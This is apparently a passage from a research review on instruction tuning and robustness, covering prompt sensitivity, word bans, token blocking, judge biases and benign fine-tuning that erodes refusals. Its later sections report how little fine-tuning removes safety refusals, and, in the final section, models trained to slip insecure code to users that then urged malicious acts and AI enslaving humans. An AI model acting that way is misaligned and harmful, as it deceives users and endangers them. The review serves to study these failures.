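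| Model | Zero-shot, base | Zero-shot, instruct | Eight examples, base | Eight examples, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
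| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The largest zero-shot deficit is 32.67 points, for Llama3-70B. Munjal and colleagues conclude that instruct models depend on particular prompting patterns. But the instruct models' zero-shot scores are hard to believe as measures of mathematical ability. Kimi-K2 has a trillion parameters but scored 17 points lower than Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than a thousand times smaller. Four instruct models of very different strength scored between 67% and 70%. Something in the test probably lowered their scores, and there are several possible causes.

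The sampling differed most. For the base models, the researchers forced 20 different first tokens and let the model continue from each, which produces varied attempts. They sampled the instruct models at a temperature of 0.05, at which most attempts are nearly identical. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try. With 20 independent tries, its chance of at least one success is

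$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88,$$

but if all 20 tries are copies of the first, it is still 10%. The scoring therefore gave the base models something close to 20 chances and the instruct models little more than one.

The prompts and the methods of extracting answers also differed. The instruct models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired malformed output where it could. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the first final answer. With eight examples, the score of the instruct version of Llama3-70B rose from 58% to 92% under the same sampling. The examples may well have shown it how to lay out an answer, since eight worked problems can't have taught it school arithmetic. The study doesn't separate the effects of the JSON requirement, the extraction and the chat template, so any of them could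 have contributed. A fair test would use the same sampling and extraction method for both versions.

Munjal and colleagues also used MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations such as risk scores and drug doses. In the zero-shot test, six of the eight base models did better than their instruct versions. Base Llama3-70B, for example, scored 51.7%, against 44.9% for the instruct version. The sampling and extraction problems also apply here, and some of the numbers look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of seven categories, and every score for base Qwen3-0.6B with one example matches the score for base Qwen3-8B with none.

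### When the problem itself changes

Rewording a problem does not change the correct answer. Math-Perturb Hard instead alters competition problems so that the original method no longer works. A model that has memorized a method for a familiar type of problem may apply it anyway and fail. Munjal and colleagues tested four instruct models on the original and altered problems and scored the answers with two programs. Each cell shows the percentage solved on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

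| Model | First scoring program | Second scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0 → 39.8 | 84.4 → 68.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 59.8 → 22.2 | 56.8 → 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.2 → 77.8 | 89.4 → 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.2 → 76.3 | 88.6 → 64.9 |

All four models did much worse on the altered problems, but this doesn't show that tuning made them less robust. The study gives no results for their base models, whose scores might have dropped just as much. The altered problems are also harder by design, so even a model with no memorized methods would probably score lower on them.

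The results depend almost as much on the scoring program as on the problems. For Qwen3-14B, the drop is 38 points with one program and 16 with the other. The programs compare written formulas and can reject a correct answer because of its notation. One failed to recognize a fraction because the model had used a different command to display it, and both rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)". On the original problems, the instruct version of Qwen3-14B scored either 10.8 or 0.8 points below its base model, depending on the program. Instruct and base models format their answers differently, so a strict scoring program can make a difference in formatting look like a difference in ability.

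### Changing the loss or the instructions

Researchers have tried to reduce prompt sensitivity by changing how they tune. Sun and colleagues added a small set of trainable vectors to the input and adjusted them so that equivalent instructions produced similar internal states, which improved accuracy with unfamiliar instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues changed the loss itself. The usual loss counts only the tokens of the response, while theirs gives the request and the response separate weights. For a request with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

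$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda_r \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Setting $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$ gives the usual loss, and setting both to 1 gives the loss of pretraining. The researchers tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which took 525 training runs.

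Lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity, and a moderate weight gave the best balance between low sensitivity and good benchmark scores. The best weights in each setting raised the average score over five benchmarks by 6.55% relative to the usual loss. The average for Mistral-7B tuned on the Alpaca-Cleaned data rose from 53.2 to 64.0, but the gain was under 5% in nine of the 15 settings. The researchers also chose the best weights using the same benchmarks, which exaggerates the benefit because the highest of 35 scores is partly due to luck.

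Sensitivity may have dropped because a lower weight on the response left the model closer to its base model and less certain of its answers, rather than because it understood requests better. This could lower POSIX even if rewording changed as many answers as before. Developers using the method would also need to tune the weights, because the best weights differed between models, datasets and benchmarks.

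In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions of about 123,000 training examples, usually a quarter of the words in each. They did not change the responses or the training loss. They tuned four base models on versions of this data in which none, some or all of the instructions were damaged, then tested them with clean and damaged instructions. They also tested the base models, which allows a paired comparison with the tuned ones. The table gives accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with clean instructions and then with all instructions damaged.

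| Model | Base | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with half the instructions damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7 → 54.9 | 66.8 → 50.6 | 67.0 → 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 → 55.0 | 63.0 → 56.5 | 62.7 → 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.7 → 68.1 | 83.8 → 70.8 | 83.3 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.3 → 68.1 | 81.8 → 70.1 | 81.2 → 70.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case in this literature of ordinary instruction tuning causing a loss that clean instructions don't reveal. After tuning, its accuracy was unchanged with clean instructions but 4.3 points below the base model's with damaged ones. Damaging half the instructions during training removed nearly all of that loss. The other three models did better with damaged instructions after ordinary tuning than before it, and training with damaged instructions either improved their results by at most half a point or made them slightly worse. On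 MMLU, every version of every model lost about 5 to 7 points when the instructions were damaged, so neither kind of tuning made much difference.

The same experiment included GSM8K, but those results are unusable. Base Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.9% with clean instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions were damaged, and 42.7% when all of them were. More damage should not raise accuracy, so the scoring probably went wrong.

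Some of the damage also changes the instruction's meaning. In one test item, "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" became "Which sentence has the following adjective order", and the tuned Llama-3.1-70B chose the wrong sentence. A careful person might have done the same, because without the word "correct" it is unclear what to look for. The model answered similar items correctly when the damage was only misspelled words or missing function words.

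Training can tolerate even more damage than this. Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions whose words they had completely shuffled, and it scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard with clean instructions, compared with 60.9% after tuning on the original instructions. The difference is within the noise, which suggests that the model learned little from the exact wording of the instructions and got most of what it needed from the task inputs and responses.

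## Forbidding a comma or a common word

A request can also restrict how the model writes its answer. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added bans on commas or common words to ordinary questions, instruction-tuned models gave much shorter and less thorough answers. The base models' answers changed far less. This appears to fit the strong hypothesis. But when another group blocked models' preferred words during generation, without any instruction in the prompt, tuned models usually held up better than base models on arithmetic.

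### Eight bans on forty questions

The 40 questions ask for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." Six of the eight bans cover commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", and a set of five linking words such as "however" and "therefore". The other two combine the comma ban with the colon ban or the list ban. The researchers tested seven instruct models and three base models. GPT-4o rated a free answer and a restricted answer to each question, shown in random order, from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The table gives averages over the eight bans.

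| Model | Base, free → restricted | Change | Instruct, free → restricted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.36 → 5.88 | −8% | 8.89 → 6.59 | −25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.01 → 5.33 | −11% | 8.28 → 6.84 | −17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.82 → 6.23 | +7% | 8.97 → 4.66 | −48.1% |

The judge rated the unconstrained answer higher in 78% to nearly 100% of the instruct models' pairs and in 45% to 59% of the base models' pairs. The commercial model GPT-4o-mini lost 31%, and OLMo-3-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B lost about 38% each. Losses for Llama and Mistral were similar whether GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, so the result doesn't depend on a judge from OpenAI.

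The answers also became much shorter. Banning commas cut Llama's average answer from 685 tokens to 297. Qwen explained how vaccines work in 402 words with seven numbered steps, but wrote only a 55-word paragraph when it had to avoid "the".

Few users forbid commas, so the researchers also tried instructions that a company might use. Asking for a professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. Telling Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" shortened its average answer from 448 words to 113 and reduced its comprehensiveness by 40%.

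Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that tuning teaches a narrow set of templates for thorough answers, and that the model falls back on a minimal answer when a ban removes a token the templates need. The results for individual bans don't fit this hypothesis well. An explanation rarely needs a semicolon, but banning semicolons caused a 26% drop for Llama, compared with 31% for commas. Banning lists, which are part of the supposed template, did the least damage in all three models.

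Another possibility is that models learn to be brief whenever a prompt contains a rule they might break. If each sentence has a 5% chance of breaking a ban, a 30-sentence answer complies 21% of the time and an eight-sentence answer 66%. Training that rewards compliance could therefore favor short answers, although the study didn't test this.

### How much content the answers lose

To measure the loss without relying on ratings, the researchers had GPT-4o list the factual claims in free answers to eight of the questions and check which ones the restricted answers still conveyed. On average, they conveyed 49.8% of the claims. The bans may not have caused all of the loss, because two free answers to a question such as "How can I improve my time management skills?" would also differ in their advice. The study has no figure for this ordinary variation, but Mistral's answers under the list ban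 give a rough idea of it. They were slightly longer than its free answers but conveyed only 59.2% of the claims in them. If a second free answer would convey a similar share, the bans removed much less than half of the content, except perhaps in Qwen, which kept 38.2%.

Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering also compared the answers. They didn't know which answer was restricted, though a text without "the" is easy to notice. Each figure is the drop in the average rating from free to restricted answers.

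| Criteria | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (such as coverage and helpfulness) | 25.6% | 16.3% | 44.0% |
| Presentation (conciseness and readability) | 14.9% | 7.0% | 29.4% |

If the raters had only disliked the awkward prose, presentation should have suffered most.

Banning words can shorten a model's answers without harming its reasoning when the task only requires a correct final answer. In *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) told six tuned models to avoid 20 filler words such as "very" and "basically". Their answers became shorter, and their average accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 83.0% to 89.0%, though GPT-4o-mini didn't improve. The ban itself may not have caused the gain, since a longer prompt that banned nothing and told the models to check their assumptions raised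 accuracy to 87.2%.

### Scoring answers singly or side by side

The measured loss depends heavily on whether the judge scores answers one at a time or side by side. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the restricted ones scored only 3.5% lower than the free ones. When it compared them side by side, the loss was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, single scores showed no loss, while side-by-side comparison showed a loss of 12.9%. A short, accurate answer can score well when there is no fuller answer to compare it with. A developer who adds a style rule to a chatbot and checks only single scores could therefore miss most of the loss.

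The judge also received different instructions under the two methods. For the single score, which averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, it was told to ignore formatting. For the side-by-side score, it rated comprehensiveness, defined partly as "structured explanation", and was told to use the full scale. Some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4% must come from these differences.

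Side-by-side judging can also exaggerate small differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four judge models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them side by side. The researchers also rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, which reversed about 35% of the side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts based on single scores. Unrestricted answers are much longer than restricted ones, so a preference for wordiness would inflate the measured loss.

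In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges in the study of word bans, on 29 pairs of good answers. It regularly picked a winner, although when it scored the answers separately, their average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10. Over 50 repeats, an average of 13% of its verdicts went against its own majority. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched pairs, and random errors couldn't produce a preference for the unrestricted answer in 97.5% of Llama's pairs. The judge's inconsistency therefore leaves the size of that preference uncertain, but not its direction.

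Single scores don't give the true size of the effect either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that side-by-side judgments agree better with human ones, even though verbosity and tone influence them more. The human raters can't settle the question here because they also compared answers in pairs. Having people read just one answer each and then take a short test on the topic would help.

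### Writing first and rewriting second

A model might write less under a ban because it can't write at length without the forbidden token. To test this, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let each model answer freely and then told it to rewrite the answer under the ban. The rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length in Llama, 91% in Mistral and 59% in Qwen. Qwen's rewritten explanation of vaccines had 323 words and all seven steps, without using "the". Qwen did have trouble writing at length without commas. Its comma-free rewrites reached only 40% of the original length, up from 9% when it answered under the ban directly.

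These percentages measure length, not quality, and rewriting is easier than composing because the content is already in the prompt. But the result rules out a general inability to write long answers under these bans, and it offers a practical remedy that requires a second call to the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that the same remedy works for output formats. Open instruct models lost accuracy when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and most of the loss disappeared when they answered freely first and reformatted afterwards.

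Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the collapse a planning failure, meaning that the model settles on a short answer before it starts writing. Llama's opening tokens fit this account, since its free answers begin with a bold heading and its restricted ones with plain prose. The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict the length of an answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. If $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $\hat{\ell}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{\ell}$ the average length, the quality of the predictions is

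$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\ell_i - \hat{\ell}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})^2}.$$

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The best layer scored 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen.

These values are less impressive than they look, because the 120 prompts were the 40 questions in three versions: free, without commas and without "the". A probe can do well just by detecting that the prompt contains a ban. Suppose free answers average 400 words and restricted ones 50, with a standard deviation of 60 words within each group. Since two thirds of the prompts contain a ban, the average is about 167 words, and the variance between the groups is

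$$\tfrac{2}{3}(50-167)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(400-167)^2 \approx 27{,}200.$$

The variance within the groups is $60^2 = 3{,}600$. A probe that detected only the ban would therefore reach an $R^2$ of $27{,}200 / 30{,}800 \approx 0.88$. If the probes did detect only the ban, that would also explain why they worked best in the models that the bans affected most. Training and testing a probe on free prompts alone would show whether the hidden state contains a more detailed plan.

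For base models the values were negative, −4.04 in Llama and −0.59 in Qwen, and the researchers conclude that tuning created the signal. But they had only 30 examples for the base models, and a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit noise. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small neural networks as probes and could predict response length from the prompt in base models too, though less accurately than in tuned ones. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen a signal that pretraining already produced.

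### Whether tuning created the fragility

The base models had less to lose, because an explanation that already lacks examples and detail can't lose them when the user forbids commas. Llama's instruct version scored 2.53 points above its base model without a ban and 0.71 points above it with one. Mistral's lead shrank from 2.27 points to 1.51, and Qwen's instruct version went from 3.15 points above its base to 1.57 below it. By these figures, someone who has to impose such a ban is still better off with the instruct version of Llama or Mistral, but not of Qwen.

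Even this comparison is rough, because each restricted answer was scored alongside an unrestricted answer from the same model. The instruct models' unrestricted answers were stronger than the base models', and the contrast probably lowered the instruct models' scores for restricted answers relative to the base models'. Qwen's true deficit may therefore be smaller. Comparing a base model's restricted answers directly with those of its instruct version would settle this.

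It is also unclear whether the base models obeyed the bans. The researchers report average compliance of 94% and 96% for the instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, but they do not report compliance for any base model. A small average change in a base model may therefore mean only that it ignored the bans.

The results for single bans suggest that the base models didn't ignore every ban. The table shows the percentage change in comprehensiveness for the base model, then the instruct model.

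| Ban | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −18, −31 | −8, −24 | −2, −71 |
| Semicolons | −20, −26 | −10, −13 | +7, −41 |
| The word "the" | −23, −24 | −24, −20 | +5, −51 |
| Linking words | −3, −22 | +1, −16 | −6, −36 |
| Lists | +12, −17 | −6, −3 | +16, −18 |

Forbidding "the" hurt the base versions of Llama and Mistral about as much as their instruct versions. With Qwen, every ban hurt the instruct version far more than the base version. Base Llama's average loss is small partly because the two bans that involve lists improved its answers, perhaps because continuous prose kept them focused. Without those two bans, its average loss is 14.5%, still only about half of the instruct version's 27%. Each figure in the table comes from 40 pairs, so small differences mean little.

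Tuning probably made these models more sensitive to bans, but the evidence is strong only for Qwen. For Llama and Mistral, much of the apparent fragility could be because the tuned models started with higher scores and the base models didn't follow the instruction.

### Blocking words during generation

A test that doesn't rely on the model following an instruction avoids that last problem. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) left the prompt unchanged and blocked tokens during generation. Whenever the model's most probable next token would start a new word, the software set that token's probability to zero, and the model continued with the second most probable token. The software exempted tokens that complete a word, since blocking those mostly produces broken words. In harsher versions, it blocked the top two, four or eight candidates.

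The researchers took the GSM8K problems that each model had solved normally and counted how many it still solved with its top choices blocked.

| Model | Still correct, base | Still correct, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 85% |

With the top eight candidates blocked, the instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B still solved 51% and 30% of their problems, respectively, while both base versions solved less than 8%. Each percentage refers to the problems that the model itself could solve, so the stronger instruct models probably started with harder sets, which makes their advantage more convincing. The advantage also persisted when the researchers sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable remaining one.

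Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from tuning. Its instruct version usually failed by repeating a fragment or never reaching an answer, not by making an arithmetic mistake, and a longer token limit didn't help. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the instruct version kept 75% of its normal accuracy, while the base version kept 36%. Two sizes are too few to show where the benefit begins or whether size causes it.

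The advantage was also mostly limited to arithmetic. On TriviaQA, the two versions differed little in any family; those of Llama-3.1-8B kept 53% and 45% of their correct answers. MMLU was uninformative because the blocked token was often the answer letter. On a programming test, nearly every score fell to zero, since a word like "return" has no synonym in Python. Developers usually include many worked mathematics problems in post-training, so the instruct models may have had more practice at writing solutions in different words.

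Kamijo and colleagues go further and argue that the tuned models withstood a stronger disturbance. They measure its strength at each blocked word as

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{preferred token})}{P(\text{token used instead})}.$$

When only the top token is blocked, the disturbance $\Delta S$ is the margin in bits between that token and the next. If their probabilities are 80% and 5%, $\Delta S$ is 4 bits, and if they are 40% and 20%, it is 1 bit. The average $\Delta S$ was higher in the instruct versions of Qwen, OLMo and Gemma than in their base versions. But like any raw margin, $\Delta S$ also grows when tuning only scales up the logits, which wouldn't change the text the model produces under blocking. A higher $\Delta S$ therefore doesn't show that a tuned model is robust to a larger disturbance. The evidence for its robustness is the share of problems it still solved.

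### Being told and being prevented

A ban in the prompt can change the model's whole approach to the answer, because the model receives it before writing anything. But the ban also names the forbidden word, which can lead the model to use it. According to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model told to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" often answers "Paris". Blocking the word during generation gives the model no warning, and it has to continue with one of the remaining tokens. Because blocking makes both base and instruct models comply fully, it allows a fairer comparison between them.

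The two studies don't contradict each other, but together they rule out the general claim that tuning makes models fragile when they can't use their preferred words. The comma study banned one token for the whole answer and rated how thorough the explanations were. Kamijo and colleagues blocked a different word at almost every step and checked whether the final number was right. A model could get the arithmetic right under that blocking and still write thin explanations when a user forbids commas.

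Two studies applied both kinds of restriction to the same instruct models. Lee and colleagues found that asking open models for a format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing the format by blocking invalid tokens lowered it by only another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues infer from GPT-4o-mini's 31% loss that such robustness to formats doesn't extend to word bans. But GPT-4o-mini is older than those three models, which could also explain the difference.

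Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play the party game Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related ones. They either told Gemma-3-4B's instruct version to avoid the related words or blocked those words as it wrote. A second copy of the model then tried to guess the word. The right answer was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of the blocked descriptions and 11.3% of the instructed ones. The researchers suggest that an instructed model becomes too cautious and says too little, which resembles the collapse under comma bans. However, the difference is only about 11 of 194 cards, and up to seven of the blocked descriptions broke the rules, mostly by containing the word to be guessed.

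No one appears to have tested base and instruct models on questions that call for long explanations while software blocked commas without any instruction to avoid them. If instruct models still wrote full answers, the collapse would be a learned reaction to being given a rule, and developers could try to correct it by training on thorough answers that obey such rules. If the answers shrank, the models would depend on the comma itself, as the template explanation predicts.

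## Further fine-tuning on harmless data

Most of the comparisons so far end with the instruct model that a developer releases. A hospital or law firm may then fine-tune that model again on medical questions or contract clauses, and check only whether it has improved at them. But developers also train instruct models to refuse dangerous requests, and further fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when every new example is harmless. The loss ranges across studies from almost nothing to most of a model's refusals, and much of that variation comes from how the training was done.

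### Lost refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on either Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets of everyday requests and answers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The increases were somewhat smaller with Dolly.

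Both models are now old, but newer ones can lose more of their safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. In a version of Llama first trained on about 10,000 additional refusals, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 59.6%.

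Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Since guessing gets 25%, it lost 31% of its advantage over guessing, and a developer who ran any standard benchmark would have noticed. Qwen lost 9% of its advantage on MMLU and less than a point on BoolQ, so a developer who checked only BoolQ would have had no warning that its refusals had fallen by 61%.

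Fine-tuning on other harmless data did not measurably reduce safety. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 or 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset. Unsafe answers stayed at 0.0% and 0.19%, compared with 18.5% after Alpaca, and the ORCA models followed instructions about as well or slightly better. The reason for the difference in safety is unclear. ORCA was more similar than Alpaca to a set of safety examples, but its similarity score was only 0.013 on a scale that runs to 1, which Kim and colleagues consider too low to explain the difference.

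Specialist data have given mixed results too. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted small instruct models to healthcare, law and finance. In the two models that had refused most harmful requests before this training, the share they didn't refuse rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about 7 points in Gemma after healthcare training and rose by about 2 in Llama 3.2 1B after legal or financial training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested existing medical models and found that the UltraMedical models were safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

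### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Paramkusham's small losses and the large ones in Guo's experiment came from different kinds of training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Paramkusham used LoRA throughout, and Guo and colleagues tried both methods. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, then MMLU accuracy in percent.

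| Model | Training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | full | 6.2 / 68.6 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 71.2 / 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2 / 68.6 | 2.4 / 68.2 | 44.8 / 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | full | 7.3 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 69.7 | 57.9 / 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3 / 74.3 | 4.5 / 74.2 | 9.1 / 71.7 |

LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples did not reduce refusals. On 5,000 examples, it removed many of Llama's refusals but lowered its MMLU score by only about 3 points, so LoRA can cause damage that a knowledge test doesn't detect. These benchmarks measure only what the models retained, so they can't show whether LoRA preserved refusals partly because the models learned less from Alpaca. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced Llama's MMLU score to near chance, which suggests that the training was too aggressive for practical use.

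LoRA also harms factual accuracy less than full fine-tuning does. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, started from base models, so their results concern the initial instruction tuning. They had a tuned model write an answer, then checked how highly its base model ranked each token in the same context. After LoRA, the two models' token choices mostly matched, and the differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, so LoRA had mainly changed how responses begin. Full fine-tuning changed token choices throughout the sentence and made answers less accurate. When a fully tuned model made an error, the incorrect words often came from a training example on a similar topic.

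The comparison probably exaggerates LoRA's advantage. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for both methods, but LoRA usually needs a higher one. Guo and colleagues set LoRA's rate four times as high as the rate for full fine-tuning. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the LoRA models had moved less far from their base models, not because low-rank changes are inherently safer.

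### Teaching a model new facts

A company may fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, such as the details of its products. This seems to be riskier than training on facts the model already has. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies in which training on unfamiliar facts made models invent more, in both short answers and longer texts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates the effect of new facts from that of fine-tuning itself. The researchers trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on held-out questions. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and reached 93% on the held-out questions. As it began to learn the unfamiliar facts, that score fell by about 15 points, and it stopped falling once the model had learned them. When the researchers left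 the unfamiliar facts out of training, the score stayed stable. Stopping after the first pass would therefore have avoided most of the damage, but the model would also have learned few of the new facts.

Refusals may follow a similar pattern. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, using either the original answers or answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers increased harmful answers far less. However, the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to their base versions. If the researchers used the base versions, the model had few trained refusals to lose, and the rise in harmful answers may only mean that it had learned to answer requests.

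### Why refusals are easily disturbed

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier work. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a response, or depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also tend to return to what it learned in pretraining, which involved far more data. These explanations are compatible, and each implies that a small change to the weights could undo much of the safety training.

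The best evidence that the first words of a response matter comes from Guo and colleagues, who made the damaged Llama models begin each response with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without any further training, this cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate to 0% in models that had been fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. So few examples probably couldn't teach refusal from scratch, which means the models must have kept much of what they needed to recognize a harmful request.

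Guo and colleagues locate the failure in the last layers. They define a refusal margin as the highest logit among words that begin a refusal minus the highest among words that begin a compliant answer. Copying the final layer's state from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of this margin. But the model computes its logits directly from that state, so copying it would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage began. The gradual rise in the effect of copying over earlier layers is more informative.

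Their other evidence is sharpness, which measures how strongly the log-probability of a refusal responds to a small change in the weights. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions. This could be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause. If a token has probability $p$ and logit $z$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

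When the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this derivative rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Sharpness would therefore tend to increase whenever refusals became less likely, whatever the cause.

A simpler experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem. They added random noise to a model's weights, and its refusals failed before its general usefulness did. Refusals can therefore break down without a conflict with particular training examples. Guo and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning Llama on even the Alpaca examples least in conflict with safety training raised its rate of unsafe answers to between 53% and 67%.

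### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. A later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

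These training data were not harmless in the ordinary sense, because every example showed an assistant providing code with a security flaw without mentioning it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehavior largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not just from the code.

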